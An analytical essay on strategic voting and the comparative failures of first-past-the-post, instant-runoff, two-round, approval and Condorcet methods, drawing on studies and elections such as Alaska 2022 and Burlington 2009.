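The original 100 voters show why this causes trouble. A has 40 votes, B has 33 and C has 27, but the 60 voters who support B or C all rank A last. B wins if 8 of C's supporters switch to B, and C wins if 14 of B's supporters switch to C. Expectations about which of them is A's main rival can be self-fulfilling. If everybody expects it to be B, C's supporters have reason to switch, and B can win by as much as 60 to 40. The same applies to C if everybody expects a race between A and C.

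If nobody knows whether B or C is ahead, each candidate's supporters may hold out and wait for the other group to give way. Some voters in each group can even switch to the other's candidate. If 8 of C's supporters switched to B and 14 of B's switched to C, B would have 27 votes, C would have 33 and A would still win with 40. *One Person Many Votes* (2008) traces this problem of a divided majority and a united minority at least as far back as Borda in 1781.

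In early models, voters all knew roughly how the candidates stood, and usually only two candidates kept any support. Myatt (2007), in *On the Theory of Strategic Voting*, dropped that assumption. His voters want to defeat a disliked candidate by uniting behind one of two challengers, but each has only private clues about which challenger is stronger. The model has a single equilibrium, in which some people vote strategically and coordination is incomplete. Myatt also found that more strategic voting by others weakens a voter's own reason to vote strategically, so desertion does not build on itself until one challenger has no votes left.

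*Inferring Strategic Voting* (Kawai and Watanabe 2010) reviews small laboratory elections from the 1990s in which strategic voting under first-past-the-post became more likely when participants saw polls or shared a history of past votes. Real voters also have past results to go on. *The Runner-Up Effect* (Anagol and Fujiwara 2014) compares losing candidates in Brazil, India and Canada who nearly tied for second place. Those who came second were substantially more likely than those who came third to stand at later elections and to win them. Since little separated the two groups except their rank, the label of runner-up itself seems to have helped. One explanation the paper explores is that the label marks out a candidate the winner's opponents can unite behind.

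### Incentives under other voting rules

Under instant-runoff voting, C's supporters can safely rank C first if C is going to drop out anyway, because their ballots then move to B. This is the usual argument that ranked ballots let people vote sincerely, but a variation on the example shows that it does not always hold. If 27 voters rank B, C, A and 33 rank C, B, A, then B drops out and C beats A. If 10 of A's 40 supporters insincerely ranked B first, A would drop out instead and B would beat C by 67 to 33, giving A's supporters their second choice instead of their last.

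Andrew Eggers and Tobias Nowacki measured the size of these incentives, in work they summarise in the Journal of Politics' *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there in instant runoff voting?* They used the preferences of about 220,000 people from 160 election surveys. For each person, they calculated whether, and by how much, a strategic vote would give a better expected result than a sincere one under first-past-the-post and under instant-runoff voting. They repeated this for different assumptions about how well people could predict the result and how many others were voting strategically.

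When people had fairly precise expectations and few others voted strategically, the average gain from voting strategically was about five times as large under first-past-the-post. The gap widened as expectations became vaguer and strategic voting more common. The main conclusions held when Eggers and Nowacki let the voting system change people's preferences or the number of parties.

Instant-runoff voting looks less favourable if we count the voters who could gain by voting strategically instead of averaging their gains. When voters had precise expectations and others voted sincerely, a larger share could gain under instant-runoff voting than under first-past-the-post, though each gained less. These opportunities tended to disappear when voters were less certain or when others also voted strategically. Since real voters are rarely certain, the average gain is probably the better guide.

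Even when voters have little incentive to vote strategically, they may not vote sincerely. Dellis and Kröger (2024) tested in the laboratory whether instant-runoff voting is so complicated that people give up on strategy and vote sincerely. The complexity did hinder strategic voting, but participants tended to fall back on a rule of thumb rather than vote sincerely.

In theory, two-round elections also give voters less reason to desert their favourites, because they can back an outsider in the first round and still choose between the leaders in the second. Niou (2001) compared the two rules theoretically and found that strategic voting is needed more often under first-past-the-post than under a runoff. Yet voters do not seem to behave as the theory suggests. *Is there more strategic voting under plurality or majority runoff?* (2025), in the *International Political Science Review*, compares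 the two systems in presidential elections. The 2023 conference version used surveys of 74,063 people at 51 elections in 20 countries between 1988 and 2021. It found no less desertion in the first round of runoff elections than under first-past-the-post, and if anything more.

Two other studies support this. Plutowski, Weitz-Shapiro and Winters, in *Voter Beliefs and Strategic Voting in Two-Round Elections*, surveyed Brazilians about the 2018 presidential election, which had 13 candidates in the first round. They found that voters left weak candidates for strong ones about as often as in single-round elections elsewhere. *Runoff Elections in the Laboratory* (2019), by Rebecca Morton and colleagues, tested a divided majority, like B's and C's supporters, under both single-round and runoff rules. Participants concentrated their votes to a similar degree under each, even where sincere voting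 was an equilibrium only under the runoff rule. People may want to back a likely winner partly out of habit, which they carry from one system to another.

### How many people vote strategically

Published estimates of strategic voting range from a few per cent of voters to more than four in five, mostly because researchers count different things. Some count everyone who would desert a favourite with no realistic chance of winning, while others count only those who actually do. Most of the time, a strategic voter's favourite is one of the leading candidates, so the strategic vote is also the sincere one.

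Kawai and Watanabe (2013), in *Inferring Strategic Voting*, used Japanese general-election results to estimate separately how many voters are strategic and how many actually vote for someone other than their favourite. They compared similar places in different districts. If everyone votes sincerely, a liberal town in a liberal district should vote like a similar town in a conservative district where the liberal candidate has little chance. If the town in the conservative district leans more towards a centrist candidate than its population would suggest, some of its liberals are probably voting strategically. Kawai and Watanabe estimated that between 63.4 and 84.9 per cent of voters were strategic, but that only 1.4 to 4.2 per cent voted for someone other than their favourite.

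Even so few votes can change who wins seats. In the 2010 version, which had slightly different estimates, Kawai and Watanabe calculated that if everybody had voted sincerely in 175 seats, one party would have gained between 17 and 40 seats and another would have lost between 20 and 45. The changes were this large because winning margins were often small.

Eggers and Vivyan studied strategic voting in Britain using surveys of 24,923 people at the general elections of 2005, 2010 and 2015. About a third would have got a better expected result by voting for someone other than their favourite. Of that third, 38.7 per cent cast the best such vote, which is about 12.5 per cent of the whole sample. Only 3.5 per cent of those with nothing to gain voted that way. People with more to gain were more likely to desert their favourite, and around half of those with the most to gain did so.

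Older and richer people were more likely to vote strategically. Among people with a reason to desert their first choice, 41 per cent of those aged 60 or over did so, compared with 32 per cent of those under 30. The figures were 43 per cent for the richest third and 37 per cent for the poorest. Education made little difference. Eggers and Vivyan found some evidence that older people are more pragmatic about voting, while the young may care more about expressing a view or influencing later elections. The age gap in strategic voting is modest beside the gap in turnout, which also favours older people. They estimate that the young lost about 3 percentage points more of their votes than the old by departing from the best vote, whereas the gap in turnout was about 34 points.

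Several looser estimates for 2024 cover all voters, not just those with a reason to desert their first choice. Polling in UK Election Analysis' *Tactical voting* found that 19 per cent intended to vote mainly to keep another party out, about the same as in 2017. Best for Britain's *2024 General Election Impact Report* estimated that 17 per cent, or around five million people, did vote tactically. Electoral Reform Society's *A System Out of Step* reported that nearly a third planned to vote for a party other than their first choice in order to stop another. Best for Britain and the Electoral Reform Society both campaign on these matters, and a vote intended to be tactical may have no tactical value. All three figures are above the 12.5 per cent that Eggers and Vivyan's sample implies for earlier elections, perhaps because they include people whose switch could not have helped.

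### Duverger's law

In 1951 the French political scientist Maurice Duverger argued that single-round plurality elections favour a two-party system. Political scientists call this Duverger's law, although he predicted only a tendency. The reason is partly mechanical, because small parties usually win a smaller share of seats than of votes. It is also psychological, because supporters of a third party see that it can't win and vote for one of the leading two. The third party's vote then falls, which makes it look even weaker at the next election.

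Parties respond as well. Donors, activists and ambitious politicians have little reason to stay with a party that cannot win seats. Two parties with similar supporters have good reason to merge or share out the constituencies, as when the Brexit Party withdrew from Conservative seats in 2019. In Green-Armytage's simulations, first-past-the-post was the method most vulnerable both to strategic exit and to voters abandoning a favourite for a stronger candidate.

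The political scientist Gary Cox generalised the argument in *Making Votes Count* (1997). In a district with M seats, strategic voting should leave no more than M + 1 serious candidates. The weakest winner and the strongest loser compete for the last seat, so supporters of anyone further behind have a reason to switch to one of them. The limit is therefore two candidates in a single-seat district, and four in a three-seat district where each voter has one vote. In a two-round election, two candidates reach the second round, so the limit in the first round is three. Cox stressed that these are upper limits. They also depend on conditions that may not hold, such as voters caring mainly about the current election and knowing which candidates are behind.

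To test such claims, researchers need a way to count parties that gives little weight to tiny ones. The usual measure is the effective number of parties, which Markku Laakso and Rein Taagepera introduced in 1979. It is one divided by the sum of the squared vote shares:

effective number of parties = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

The effective number of parties is 1 / (0.5² + 0.5²) = 2 when two parties have equal shares. If the 100 voters vote sincerely, it is 1 / (0.40² + 0.33² + 0.27²), or about 2.9. If 8 of C's supporters switch to B, the shares become 40, 41 and 19 per cent, so B wins, and the effective number falls to about 2.7. If all 27 switch, it falls to 1.9. A few votes moving can therefore change the winner while hardly changing the effective number of parties, so strategic voting can decide the result even in a district that still has three substantial parties.

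### One round or two in Brazilian cities

Countries with first-past-the-post tend to have fewer parties than countries with proportional representation, but this alone doesn't prove Duverger right. As Rokkan argued, countries that already had many parties were more likely to abandon first-past-the-post. A better test would compare otherwise similar places with different voting rules.

Fujiwara (2011), in *A Regression Discontinuity Test of Strategic Voting and Duverger's Law*, tested for strategic voting using Brazil's mayoral elections. Municipalities with more than 200,000 voters must hold a second round if nobody wins a majority, while smaller ones elect whoever comes first. A city with 195,000 voters should otherwise be much like one with 205,000. Cities can't easily control which side of the threshold they fall on, because voters are registered by a branch of the judiciary that is independent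 of the mayors.

Fujiwara found that single-round elections made voters leave third-placed candidates for the leading two. According to Fujiwara's figures, which Leal (2017) reports in *Eleições em dois turnos, competição política e gasto público*, candidates in third place or lower took about 15 per cent of the vote under one round and about 23 per cent under two. The effect was stronger in close elections, as the pivot calculation predicts, and differences in the number of candidates, their parties or their observable characteristics could not explain it. Leal repeated the test with the 2012 elections added and found a smaller effect of 5 percentage points and an increase of 0.4 in the effective number of candidates.

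This is the best evidence here that first-past-the-post itself concentrates votes. The effect is moderate, since 15 per cent of voters in single-round cities still chose candidates outside the top two. Strategic voting also does not easily explain the whole difference between the two systems. Candidates in fourth place or lower received 4 per cent of the vote in single-round cities and 8 per cent in two-round cities, which is about half of the extra votes for candidates outside the top two. On Cox's reasoning, strategic voters should desert these candidates under either rule. Some people may feel freer to vote sincerely when a second round may follow.

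The Brazilian result seems to conflict with the surveys that found as much desertion in two-round presidential elections as under first-past-the-post. Both findings could be right. A second round gives third-placed candidates a real chance, so fewer of their supporters need to desert, while supporters of hopeless candidates may still desert as readily as under first-past-the-post. The surveys also compare countries with different parties and histories, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the voting rule.

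### Why some countries have more than two parties

NatCen's *Britain's democracy* notes that for most of the time since 1945, British voters chose between two possible single-party governments. But Canada and India also use first-past-the-post and have long had more than two important parties, as Britain now does.

Geography accounts for much of this. Duverger's argument applies to each district separately, so the two leading parties can differ between districts. Suppose A and B split the vote equally in half of a country's districts, and A and C split it equally in the other half. Every district has two parties, but nationally A has 50 per cent and B and C have 25 each, so the effective number of parties is about 2.7. In Canada, the Bloc Québécois stands only in Quebec, where it has often been one of the leading parties. India has many parties based in a single state, and the main contest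 differs from state to state. Its parties also form alliances that divide up the constituencies, so voters in a district may face two main candidates even when the winning alliance contains a dozen parties.

The pull towards two parties can strengthen suddenly. In Canada, the Liberals and Conservatives together won about 66 per cent of the vote in 2021 and about 85 per cent in 2025. Between those elections, the New Democrats, who compete with the Liberals for many of the same voters, fell from about 18 per cent to 6.

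Many British constituencies had three or more substantial parties in 2024, which geography does not explain. The national vote shares give an effective number of parties of about 4.8. Miori and Green, in *The Most Disproportionate UK Election*, used British Election Study surveys to compare the party people preferred during the campaign with the party they later voted for. On the left they found the behaviour that Duverger expected. Liberal Democrat supporters often voted Labour where they thought the race was between Labour and the Conservatives, especially if they expected it to be close. Labour supporters likewise voted Liberal Democrat where they thought the race was between the Liberal Democrats and the Conservatives. The British Election Study's *The Liberal Democrats in 2024* found a similar pattern in switching between the two parties since 2019, and compared it with the tactical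 voting of 1997.

There was little strategic voting on the right, even though 72 per cent of people who preferred Reform UK ranked the Conservatives second, and 52 per cent of those who preferred the Conservatives ranked Reform second. Most voted for their own party whatever they thought of the local race. In nearly every English seat that Labour took from the Conservatives, the two right-wing parties split their combined vote fairly evenly, with an effective number of parties between 1.75 and 2. Labour won many of these seats with fewer votes than the two had together.

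Voters might have good reasons not to desert their preferred party. Many live in safe seats, where no vote is likely to matter, and Miori and Green found that Green supporters were more willing to vote Green when they thought Labour would win easily. Others want to send a message or build up a party for the next election. A party that has just overtaken an old rival, or hopes to, will also tell its supporters that the rival should give way. This situation can change quickly. YouGov's *What is the tactical voting landscape in February 2026?* (2026) reported signs of tactical voting in by-elections on both sides of politics.

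### Does strategic voting rescue the majority's choice?

Defenders of first-past-the-post can use strategic voting to answer much of the criticism about split votes. If everybody settles on two candidates, the one the majority prefers wins, and a Condorcet loser cannot win. Agreement need not be complete. B wins if eight of C's 27 supporters switch to B, and about 10 would switch at the 38.7 per cent rate that Eggers and Vivyan found in Britain. On this view, critics who count sincere first preferences are judging the method by an election that would never take place. Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees go further in *In Praise of Manipulation* (2008), arguing that the chance to vote strategically encourages people to learn about their democracy and each other's views.

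The argument is right about A, but it doesn't guarantee that B will win. In the variation where B has 27 first preferences and C has 33, B is still the Condorcet winner. But voters who follow the polls will see a race between A and C, and if 10 of B's supporters switch to C, C wins with 43 votes to A's 40. The majority avoids its worst result, but B, who would beat C by 67 to 33, is left with 17 votes and appears to have hardly any support. When Myerson and Weber let candidates choose their positions in three-candidate races, first-past-the-post placed little restriction on where the winner stood, while approval voting led to a winner at the median voter's position.

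Strategic voting also depends on voters knowing who is ahead in their own district. In 2024, 16.5 per cent of Miori and Green's respondents thought they lived in a constituency where Labour and the Liberal Democrats were the two leading parties, but only 1.3 per cent did. Many people who do know who is ahead still prefer to vote for their favourite.

French parliamentary elections provide unusually direct evidence of this. A third candidate can join the second round by winning the votes of 12.5 per cent of registered voters, and that round then works exactly like first-past-the-post. Pons and Tricaud (2017) compared races in which the third candidate just qualified with races in which they just missed. Some of the third candidate's voters would otherwise have stayed at home. Others would have backed one of the top two, but voted for the third candidate even when that candidate was very unlikely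 to win. In a fifth of the races, their choice defeated whichever of the top two was ideologically closer to the third. These voters had already seen the first-round results, which gave them far better information than any poll.

Strategic voting therefore prevents some bad results under first-past-the-post but fails to prevent many others. Even when it works, C's supporters must give their only vote to B, so the official result understates how many of them there are. Parties can also exploit strategic voting to gain votes without winning people over. YouGov reported that Downing Street was counting on fear of Reform UK to push Liberal Democrat and Green supporters towards Labour. In the original example, instant-runoff voting also elects B, but C's 27 supporters can rank C first and do not need a poll to find out which of the two challengers is stronger.

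## How the other single-seat methods go wrong

As earlier examples showed, instant-runoff voting can eliminate the Condorcet winner because too few voters rank that candidate first, a failure called centre squeeze. The two-round system has the same weakness, while approval voting and Condorcet methods have different ones. A failure in one of these methods counts in favour of first-past-the-post only if first-past-the-post would have avoided it.

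### Alaska in August 2022

Alaska first used instant-runoff voting statewide in August 2022, in a special election for its only seat in the US House of Representatives. The candidates were Mary Peltola, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Nick Begich and Sarah Palin, a polarising figure who had run for vice-president in 2008. Clelland (2023), in *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election*, used the state's ballot records to work out how many voters chose each ranking.

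| First choice | Begich second | Palin second | Peltola second | Nobody second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peltola | 47,407 | 4,645 | – | 23,747 | 75,799 |
| Palin | 34,049 | – | 3,652 | 21,272 | 58,973 |
| Begich | – | 27,053 | 15,467 | 11,290 | 53,810 |

Begich had the fewest first preferences and was eliminated, and Peltola then beat Palin by 91,266 to 86,026. But if we assume that voters preferred the candidates they ranked to any they left off, Begich would have beaten Peltola by 87,859 to 79,451 and Palin by 101,217 to 63,618. Begich was therefore the Condorcet winner and Palin the Condorcet loser. More than 81,000 voters ranked Begich second, but their second choices never counted because their favourites reached the final round.

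First-past-the-post would also have elected Peltola on these ballots, with 40.2 per cent of the vote. Palin was a spoiler under both methods, since Begich would have won if she had not stood. A Republican primary might not have changed the result. If everyone who ranked a Republican first had voted in it for their first choice, Palin would have beaten Begich and then lost to Peltola. So Alaska is a good argument for preferring a Condorcet method to instant-runoff voting, but not for preferring first-past-the-post to it.

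The election also shows a failure of monotonicity, meaning that extra support can make a candidate lose. This cannot happen under first-past-the-post. In *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, Graham-Squire and McCune (2022) consider what would have happened if 6,000 people who voted only for Palin had instead ranked Peltola first and Palin second. Palin would have fallen to 52,973 first preferences and been eliminated instead of Begich, who would then have beaten Peltola by 87,859 to 85,451.

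The other is a no-show paradox, a failure of the participation criterion. If 6,000 of the people who ranked Palin first and Begich second had stayed at home, Palin would again have dropped out, and Begich would have beaten Peltola by 81,859 to 79,451. Because they voted, Peltola, their last choice, won instead. Either paradox would have required between 5,164 and 8,407 voters to act differently. With fewer, Begich would still have dropped out, and with more, Peltola would have won anyway.

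Palin's supporters also had a simpler way to get a better result. If about 2,600 of those who ranked Begich second had ranked him first, he would have won. Under first-past-the-post, about 22,000 of them would have had to switch. Instant-runoff voting therefore still gave voters a reason to desert their favourite, but far fewer needed to do it.

The same three candidates stood again in November 2022, along with a fourth who won less than 2 per cent. Palin again had more first preferences than Begich, by about 5,000, so her supporters seem to have voted much as before. Peltola had gained support by then and won as the Condorcet winner.

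### Burlington in 2009

The election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont, had a similar pattern, but here the two methods would have elected different people. After the minor candidates were eliminated, Kurt Wright had 3,297 votes, Bob Kiss had 2,982 and Andy Montroll had 2,554. Montroll was eliminated next, and Kiss beat Wright by 4,314 to 4,064. The rankings show that Montroll would have beaten Kiss by 4,067 to 3,477 and Wright by 4,597 to 3,668.

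Kiss was therefore a worse choice than Montroll, but a better one than Wright, whom first-past-the-post would have elected. The election also had a monotonicity failure. If 750 of Wright's supporters had moved Kiss to first place, Wright would have been eliminated and Montroll would have beaten Kiss.

Burlington repealed instant-runoff voting after this election, but single-mark ballots would not have helped Montroll, who had the fewest first preferences of the three.

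### Failures in 182 American elections

Alaska and Burlington are unusual. For *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, Graham-Squire and McCune (2023) collected ballots from 182 single-seat American elections in which nobody won a majority of first preferences. They looked for six kinds of failure, not counting winners who lacked a majority of all votes. The table gives the numbers from their list of individual cases.

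| Failure under instant-runoff voting | Elections out of 182 |
|---|---|
| The Condorcet winner lost | 2 |
| Removing one or more losing candidates would have changed the winner | 3 |
| The winner could have lost by gaining support | 3 |
| A loser could have won by losing support | 2 |
| Some voters would have done better to stay at home | 1 |
| Some voters would have done better to rank a compromise candidate first | 7 |

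Only eight elections had any of these failures, and four of those had only the last one in the table. The search may have missed a few cases, because no program can check every possible change to the ballots in a crowded race. The rates would be lower, though, if the study had included elections that someone won outright.

Some of the failures would also be almost impossible to exploit. In a 2020 race for San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, Joel Engardio lost to Myrna Melgar in the final count. Engardio could have won if some of his supporters had ranked Vilaska Nguyen, their second choice, first, because Melgar would then have been eliminated. On the published totals, this would have worked only if between 798 and 802 people had done it. With fewer, Melgar would have stayed in and won, and with more, Nguyen would have beaten Engardio.

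First-past-the-post completely avoids the third, fourth and fifth failures in the table, but it is much more prone to the others, as the earlier comparisons of spoilers, Condorcet winners and strategic voting showed. This seems a poor trade because the failures it avoids are rare.

### Exhausted ballots

Exhausted ballots are a much more common problem. In 95 of the 182 elections (52 per cent), the winner finished with less than half of the votes cast. Peltola's 91,266 votes in August 2022 were 51.5 per cent of the ballots in the final count but 48.4 per cent of those in the first. Graham-Squire and McCune reasonably advise campaigners to stop saying that ranked ballots guarantee a majority.

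Some cities make the problem worse by limiting how many candidates voters can rank. The winner lacked a majority of all votes in 57 of the 72 elections where such a limit kept voters from ranking every candidate, compared with 38 of the other 110. In the most extreme case, a San Francisco supervisor won in 2010 with 24.3 per cent of all votes.

This is not an advantage for first-past-the-post. No candidate had a majority of first preferences in any of the 182 elections, so the first-past-the-post winner would also have lacked a majority in all of them on the same votes. The instant-runoff winner also always finishes with at least as many votes as the first-past-the-post winner would have had. Candidates can only gain votes during the count, and if the first-round leader is eliminated, every remaining candidate has at least as many votes as that leader.

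Exhausted ballots matter more if they could change the winner. In Alaska, 11,290 of Begich's supporters ranked nobody else, about twice Peltola's margin over Palin. Palin would have needed about 73 per cent of them to win. Among Begich's supporters who ranked someone second, 64 per cent chose Palin, so Peltola would probably have won even if the others had ranked someone too.

*Simpler Than You Think* (2026) made similar estimates for Portland's multi-seat elections, where up to 47 per cent of ballots were exhausted by the final eliminations. In several districts, the exhausted ballots outnumbered the winning margin. But if voters had completed their ballots, the losing candidate with the best chance would have had only about an 18 per cent probability of winning, because the voters whose ballots were exhausted would have had to favour that candidate heavily.

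### Two rounds in France

The two-round system keeps the simple ballot and lets people choose again once they know the finalists. But it eliminates all but the leading candidates in a single step, so similar candidates can all miss the second round.

France's 2002 presidential election is the best-known example. Sixteen candidates stood in the first round. Jacques Chirac, the conservative president, won 19.9 per cent of the vote, ahead of Jean-Marie Le Pen of the far right with 16.9 per cent and Lionel Jospin, the Socialist prime minister, with 16.2 per cent. Jospin missed the second round by fewer than 200,000 votes, while Christiane Taubira, one of several other candidates on the left, won about 660,000. Chirac then beat Le Pen with 82 per cent.

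Instant-runoff voting would probably have put Jospin in the final count, because the smaller left-wing candidates would have dropped out first and many of their votes would have moved to him. First-past-the-post would have elected Chirac on the same votes, but only 3 percentage points ahead of Le Pen, whom most voters strongly opposed. The second round made a Le Pen victory almost impossible. However, with only one round, people might have been less willing to back minor candidates.

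The two-round system can also eliminate a centrist. In France's 2007 presidential election, François Bayrou came third with 18.6 per cent, although polls suggested that he would have beaten either finalist, Nicolas Sarkozy or Ségolène Royal. First-past-the-post would not have elected him either. The two-round system's clearest disadvantage against first-past-the-post is that the country has to hold a second vote and persuade people to return for it.

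### Approval voting in practice

Approval voting has no eliminations, so it has no centre squeeze of this kind, but its results depend on how many candidates people approve.

During France's 2002 presidential election, Jean-François Laslier and the economist Karine Van der Straeten asked voters in Orsay and Gy-les-Nonains to complete an approval ballot after casting their official vote. About 2,600 did, approving about three of the sixteen candidates on average. In similar experiments in 2007, Bayrou did much better than in the official first round. The experiments show that ordinary voters can use the ballot and that it helps candidates with broad support. But the participants were volunteers in a few places, and they had no reason to vote strategically because their approval ballots did not count.

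Two American cities have used approval voting. Fargo, North Dakota, first used it in 2020, and St. Louis, Missouri, in 2021. St. Louis uses it only in the primary, which sends the two candidates with the most approvals to a second election. According to Clelland, voters approved an average of 1.6 of the seven candidates in Fargo's 2022 mayoral election and 1.6 of the four in St. Louis's 2021 mayoral primary. In six St. Louis races for alderman with three candidates each, the average was only 1.1 or 1.2.

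Approval voting's legal position is weak. North Dakota banned it in 2025, along with ranked-choice voting, which ended its use in Fargo. Missouri voters approved a similar ban in 2024, with an exception that let St. Louis keep its existing system.

Clelland estimated how approval voting would have turned out in Alaska in August 2022. Begich could have received anywhere from 53,810 to 135,266 approvals, depending on how many people approved their second choice. If voters who ranked a second candidate had approved that candidate at the same rate in every group, Begich would have overtaken Peltola at a rate of slightly more than 35 per cent.

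That works out to about 1.25 approvals per ballot. Clelland gives 1.36, apparently overlooking the 56,309 people who ranked only one candidate. Both figures are above the averages in the three-candidate St. Louis races, so Clelland seems right that Peltola would probably still have won, though it was closer than 1.36 suggests.

Even Palin could have won, by 86,026 approvals to Peltola's 75,799, if the 27,053 people who ranked Begich first and Palin second had approved both and nobody else had approved a second candidate. The two Republicans' supporters would have faced a dilemma, since approving both would have helped to defeat Peltola but made it harder for their favourite to beat the other Republican. First-past-the-post makes this dilemma worse, because voters can mark only one candidate.

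Clelland also tested STAR voting, in which voters score each candidate from 0 to 5. The two candidates with the highest totals go to an automatic runoff, where each ballot counts for the finalist the voter scored higher. Begich would almost certainly have won, because voters could give a second choice some points and still support their favourite in the runoff.

### Condorcet methods: circles and burying

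A Condorcet method would have elected Begich and Montroll if people had voted the same way. It has difficulty when there is no Condorcet winner, which happened in only one of the 182 elections, a 2021 race for Minneapolis City Council. Robin Worlobah beat Yusra Arab by 4,056 to 4,037, Arab beat Cam Gordon by 4,324 to 4,099, and Gordon beat Worlobah by 3,708 to 3,635.

Under the minimax rule, the winner would depend on how officials measured each candidate's worst defeat. Arab would win if they used the margin, which was smallest for Arab at 19 votes, while Worlobah would win if they used the number of votes for the opponent, which was smallest for Worlobah at 3,708. A city with a Condorcet method would have to settle such details in advance, and a losing candidate might still find the result hard to accept. First-past-the-post avoids this problem, though here it would have elected Arab, who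 had the most first preferences.

Voters can also create a circle deliberately by burying a strong rival, which means insincerely ranking that rival below a weaker candidate. In Alaska, 47,407 people ranked Peltola first and Begich second. If 18,800 of them had ranked Palin second instead, Palin would have beaten Begich head to head and there would have been no Condorcet winner. A rule that falls back on instant-runoff voting would then have elected Peltola, their first choice. Minimax measured by margins would still have elected Begich, but if more than about 21,400 people had buried him, it would have elected Palin, their last choice.

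Leaving a rival unranked is less risky. McCune and colleagues calculate that Peltola would have been the Condorcet winner if about 8,500 more of Palin's supporters had ranked only Palin. Palin urged her supporters to rank nobody else, but only 36 per cent did. Candidates might urge this more strongly under a Condorcet method, where a second preference for a rival can make a voter's favourite lose.

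Nobody knows how often voters would do any of this, because governments have hardly ever used Condorcet methods for public elections. Voters might also doubt the legitimacy of the results. Whenever a Condorcet method and instant-runoff voting disagree in a three-candidate race with a Condorcet winner, that winner has the fewest first preferences, so many people might think the seat went to the candidate who came last. First-past-the-post has an advantage here because everyone can see why its winner won.

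### Do ranked ballots favour moderates?

The Alaska and Burlington elections suggest that Condorcet methods would elect more moderate candidates than instant-runoff voting. Atkinson, Foley and Ganz argued this in *Beyond the Spoiler Effect* (2024), using 100,000 simulated elections per state. They used a large national survey to place each state's voters on a line by how strongly they identified with a party. For each election, they drew four voters at random to be the candidates and assumed that everyone ranked all four by distance. Instant-runoff winners were usually much further from the median voter than Condorcet winners were, especially in polarised states.

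McCune and colleagues found that this gap almost disappears in most states when voters leave distant candidates unranked. They placed voters by how liberal or conservative the voters said they were. Across all states, with four candidates and polarised electorates, the instant-runoff winner was on average 40.6 per cent further from the median than the Condorcet winner when voters ranked every candidate, but only 2.8 per cent further when they left distant ones unranked. The difference was 5.8 per cent in a version where voters were also unsure where the candidates stood and could abstain if none was close to them.

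This objection is serious because many real voters do leave candidates off their ballots, but its strength depends on why they do so. The gap narrowed less when voters shortened their ballots at random, and in Alaska the most realistic version removed only about a third of the gap. The results for three candidates are also less clear. The next table gives the winner's average distance from the median voter in four polarised states, on a line of length 1.

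| State and voters' behaviour | First-past-the-post | Instant-runoff voting | Condorcet method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska, ideal | 0.160 | 0.134 | 0.118 |
| Alaska, realistic | 0.167 | 0.165 | 0.151 |
| California, ideal | 0.162 | 0.129 | 0.112 |
| California, realistic | 0.161 | 0.155 | 0.151 |
| Michigan, ideal | 0.227 | 0.184 | 0.158 |
| Michigan, realistic | 0.266 | 0.258 | 0.217 |
| South Carolina, ideal | 0.205 | 0.156 | 0.132 |
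| South Carolina, realistic | 0.228 | 0.219 | 0.195 |

When voters behave realistically, Condorcet methods keep a clear lead in Michigan but almost none in California. First-past-the-post does worst in every row, but instant-runoff voting is only slightly better under realistic behaviour. Campaigners who promise that ranked ballots will elect moderates should therefore expect a modest effect at best.

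None of these simulations lets candidates change their positions to suit the voting method, or voters rank more candidates when doing so becomes useful. Alaska's 2026 election for governor suggests that voters do rank more candidates when it is useful. Republican candidates urged people to rank every Republican. According to Huang's (2026) article for FairVote, *Results in Alaska’s 2026 ranked choice voting elections*, more than 67 per cent of those who ranked a Republican first also ranked a second candidate, compared with only 25 per cent of those who ranked the sole Democrat first.

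Other simulations favour Condorcet methods more strongly. In *A Head-to-Head Comparison of Alternative Voting Rules*, Zhang, Killewald and colleagues (2025) found that Condorcet methods consistently outperformed the rest by a large margin, with first-past-the-post and instant-runoff voting at the bottom on every measure. However, the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy found that in real elections, instant-runoff voting and Condorcet methods agreed so often that the choice between them would make little practical difference.

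### Simple ballots and quick counts

Defenders of first-past-the-post can argue that these comparisons overlook its greatest strength, simplicity. Everyone understands a single mark, officials can count it by hand, and each polling station only has to report one total per candidate. With five candidates, that means five numbers, while a Condorcet method needs 20, one for each candidate against each of the others. Instant-runoff voting needs the rankings themselves, and there are 325 ways to rank some or all of five candidates.

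Surveys support part of this argument. New America's *The Voting Experience* reports that 73 per cent of voters in American cities with first-past-the-post found the instructions very easy to understand, compared with 61 per cent in cities with ranked ballots. When asked how well they understood their voting method, 9.8 per cent of voters in the first-past-the-post cities said "not at all well", compared with 12.9 per cent in the ranked-ballot cities. These differences are modest, and familiarity probably explains some of them.

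Ballot errors are a stronger objection to ranked-choice voting. Stephen Pettigrew and Dylan Radley found in *Ballot Marking Errors in Ranked-Choice Voting* (2023) that nearly one in twenty voters in ranked races made a marking error. Most of these voters still had their votes counted, but officials were about ten times as likely to reject a vote in a ranked race as in other races. Errors were more common in poorer areas and in areas with more racial minority residents.

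Officials can also make mistakes when they count ranked ballots. In 2022 Alameda County in California used the wrong software setting for ballots with a blank first ranking, so it certified the wrong winner of a seat on Oakland's school board. Outside groups discovered the mistake in the published ballot data. A first-past-the-post count offers fewer opportunities for such errors.

The argument about speed is weaker. On election night, Australia's election staff run an extra count between the two candidates they expect to lead in each seat, so the result is usually clear within hours. Alaska took 15 days to produce final results in 2026, but Huang attributes this to the state's acceptance of absentee ballots for up to 15 days after the election. Those ballots would also have delayed a final first-past-the-post count. The state published ballot records from election night onwards, and FairVote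 used them to produce unofficial counts that nearly matched the official ones.

Simplicity is therefore some reason to prefer first-past-the-post to instant-runoff voting and Condorcet methods, especially where officials count by hand or many voters have little schooling. It is almost no reason to prefer first-past-the-post to approval voting, because approval ballots are just as easy to add up, and people who mark two candidates cast a valid vote instead of spoiling their ballot.

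### Campaigns for repeal

Complaints about complexity have helped opponents of ranked ballots. According to *Report Explores Partisan Preferences Toward Ranked Choice Voting*, from IGPA, a research institute at the University of Illinois, ballot measures on ranked voting failed in six states in 2024, Nevada reversed its earlier approval, and seventeen states had banned the method. These defeats show that reform is hard to win and keep, but not that ranked ballots elect worse candidates, and voters often have to judge several changes at once.

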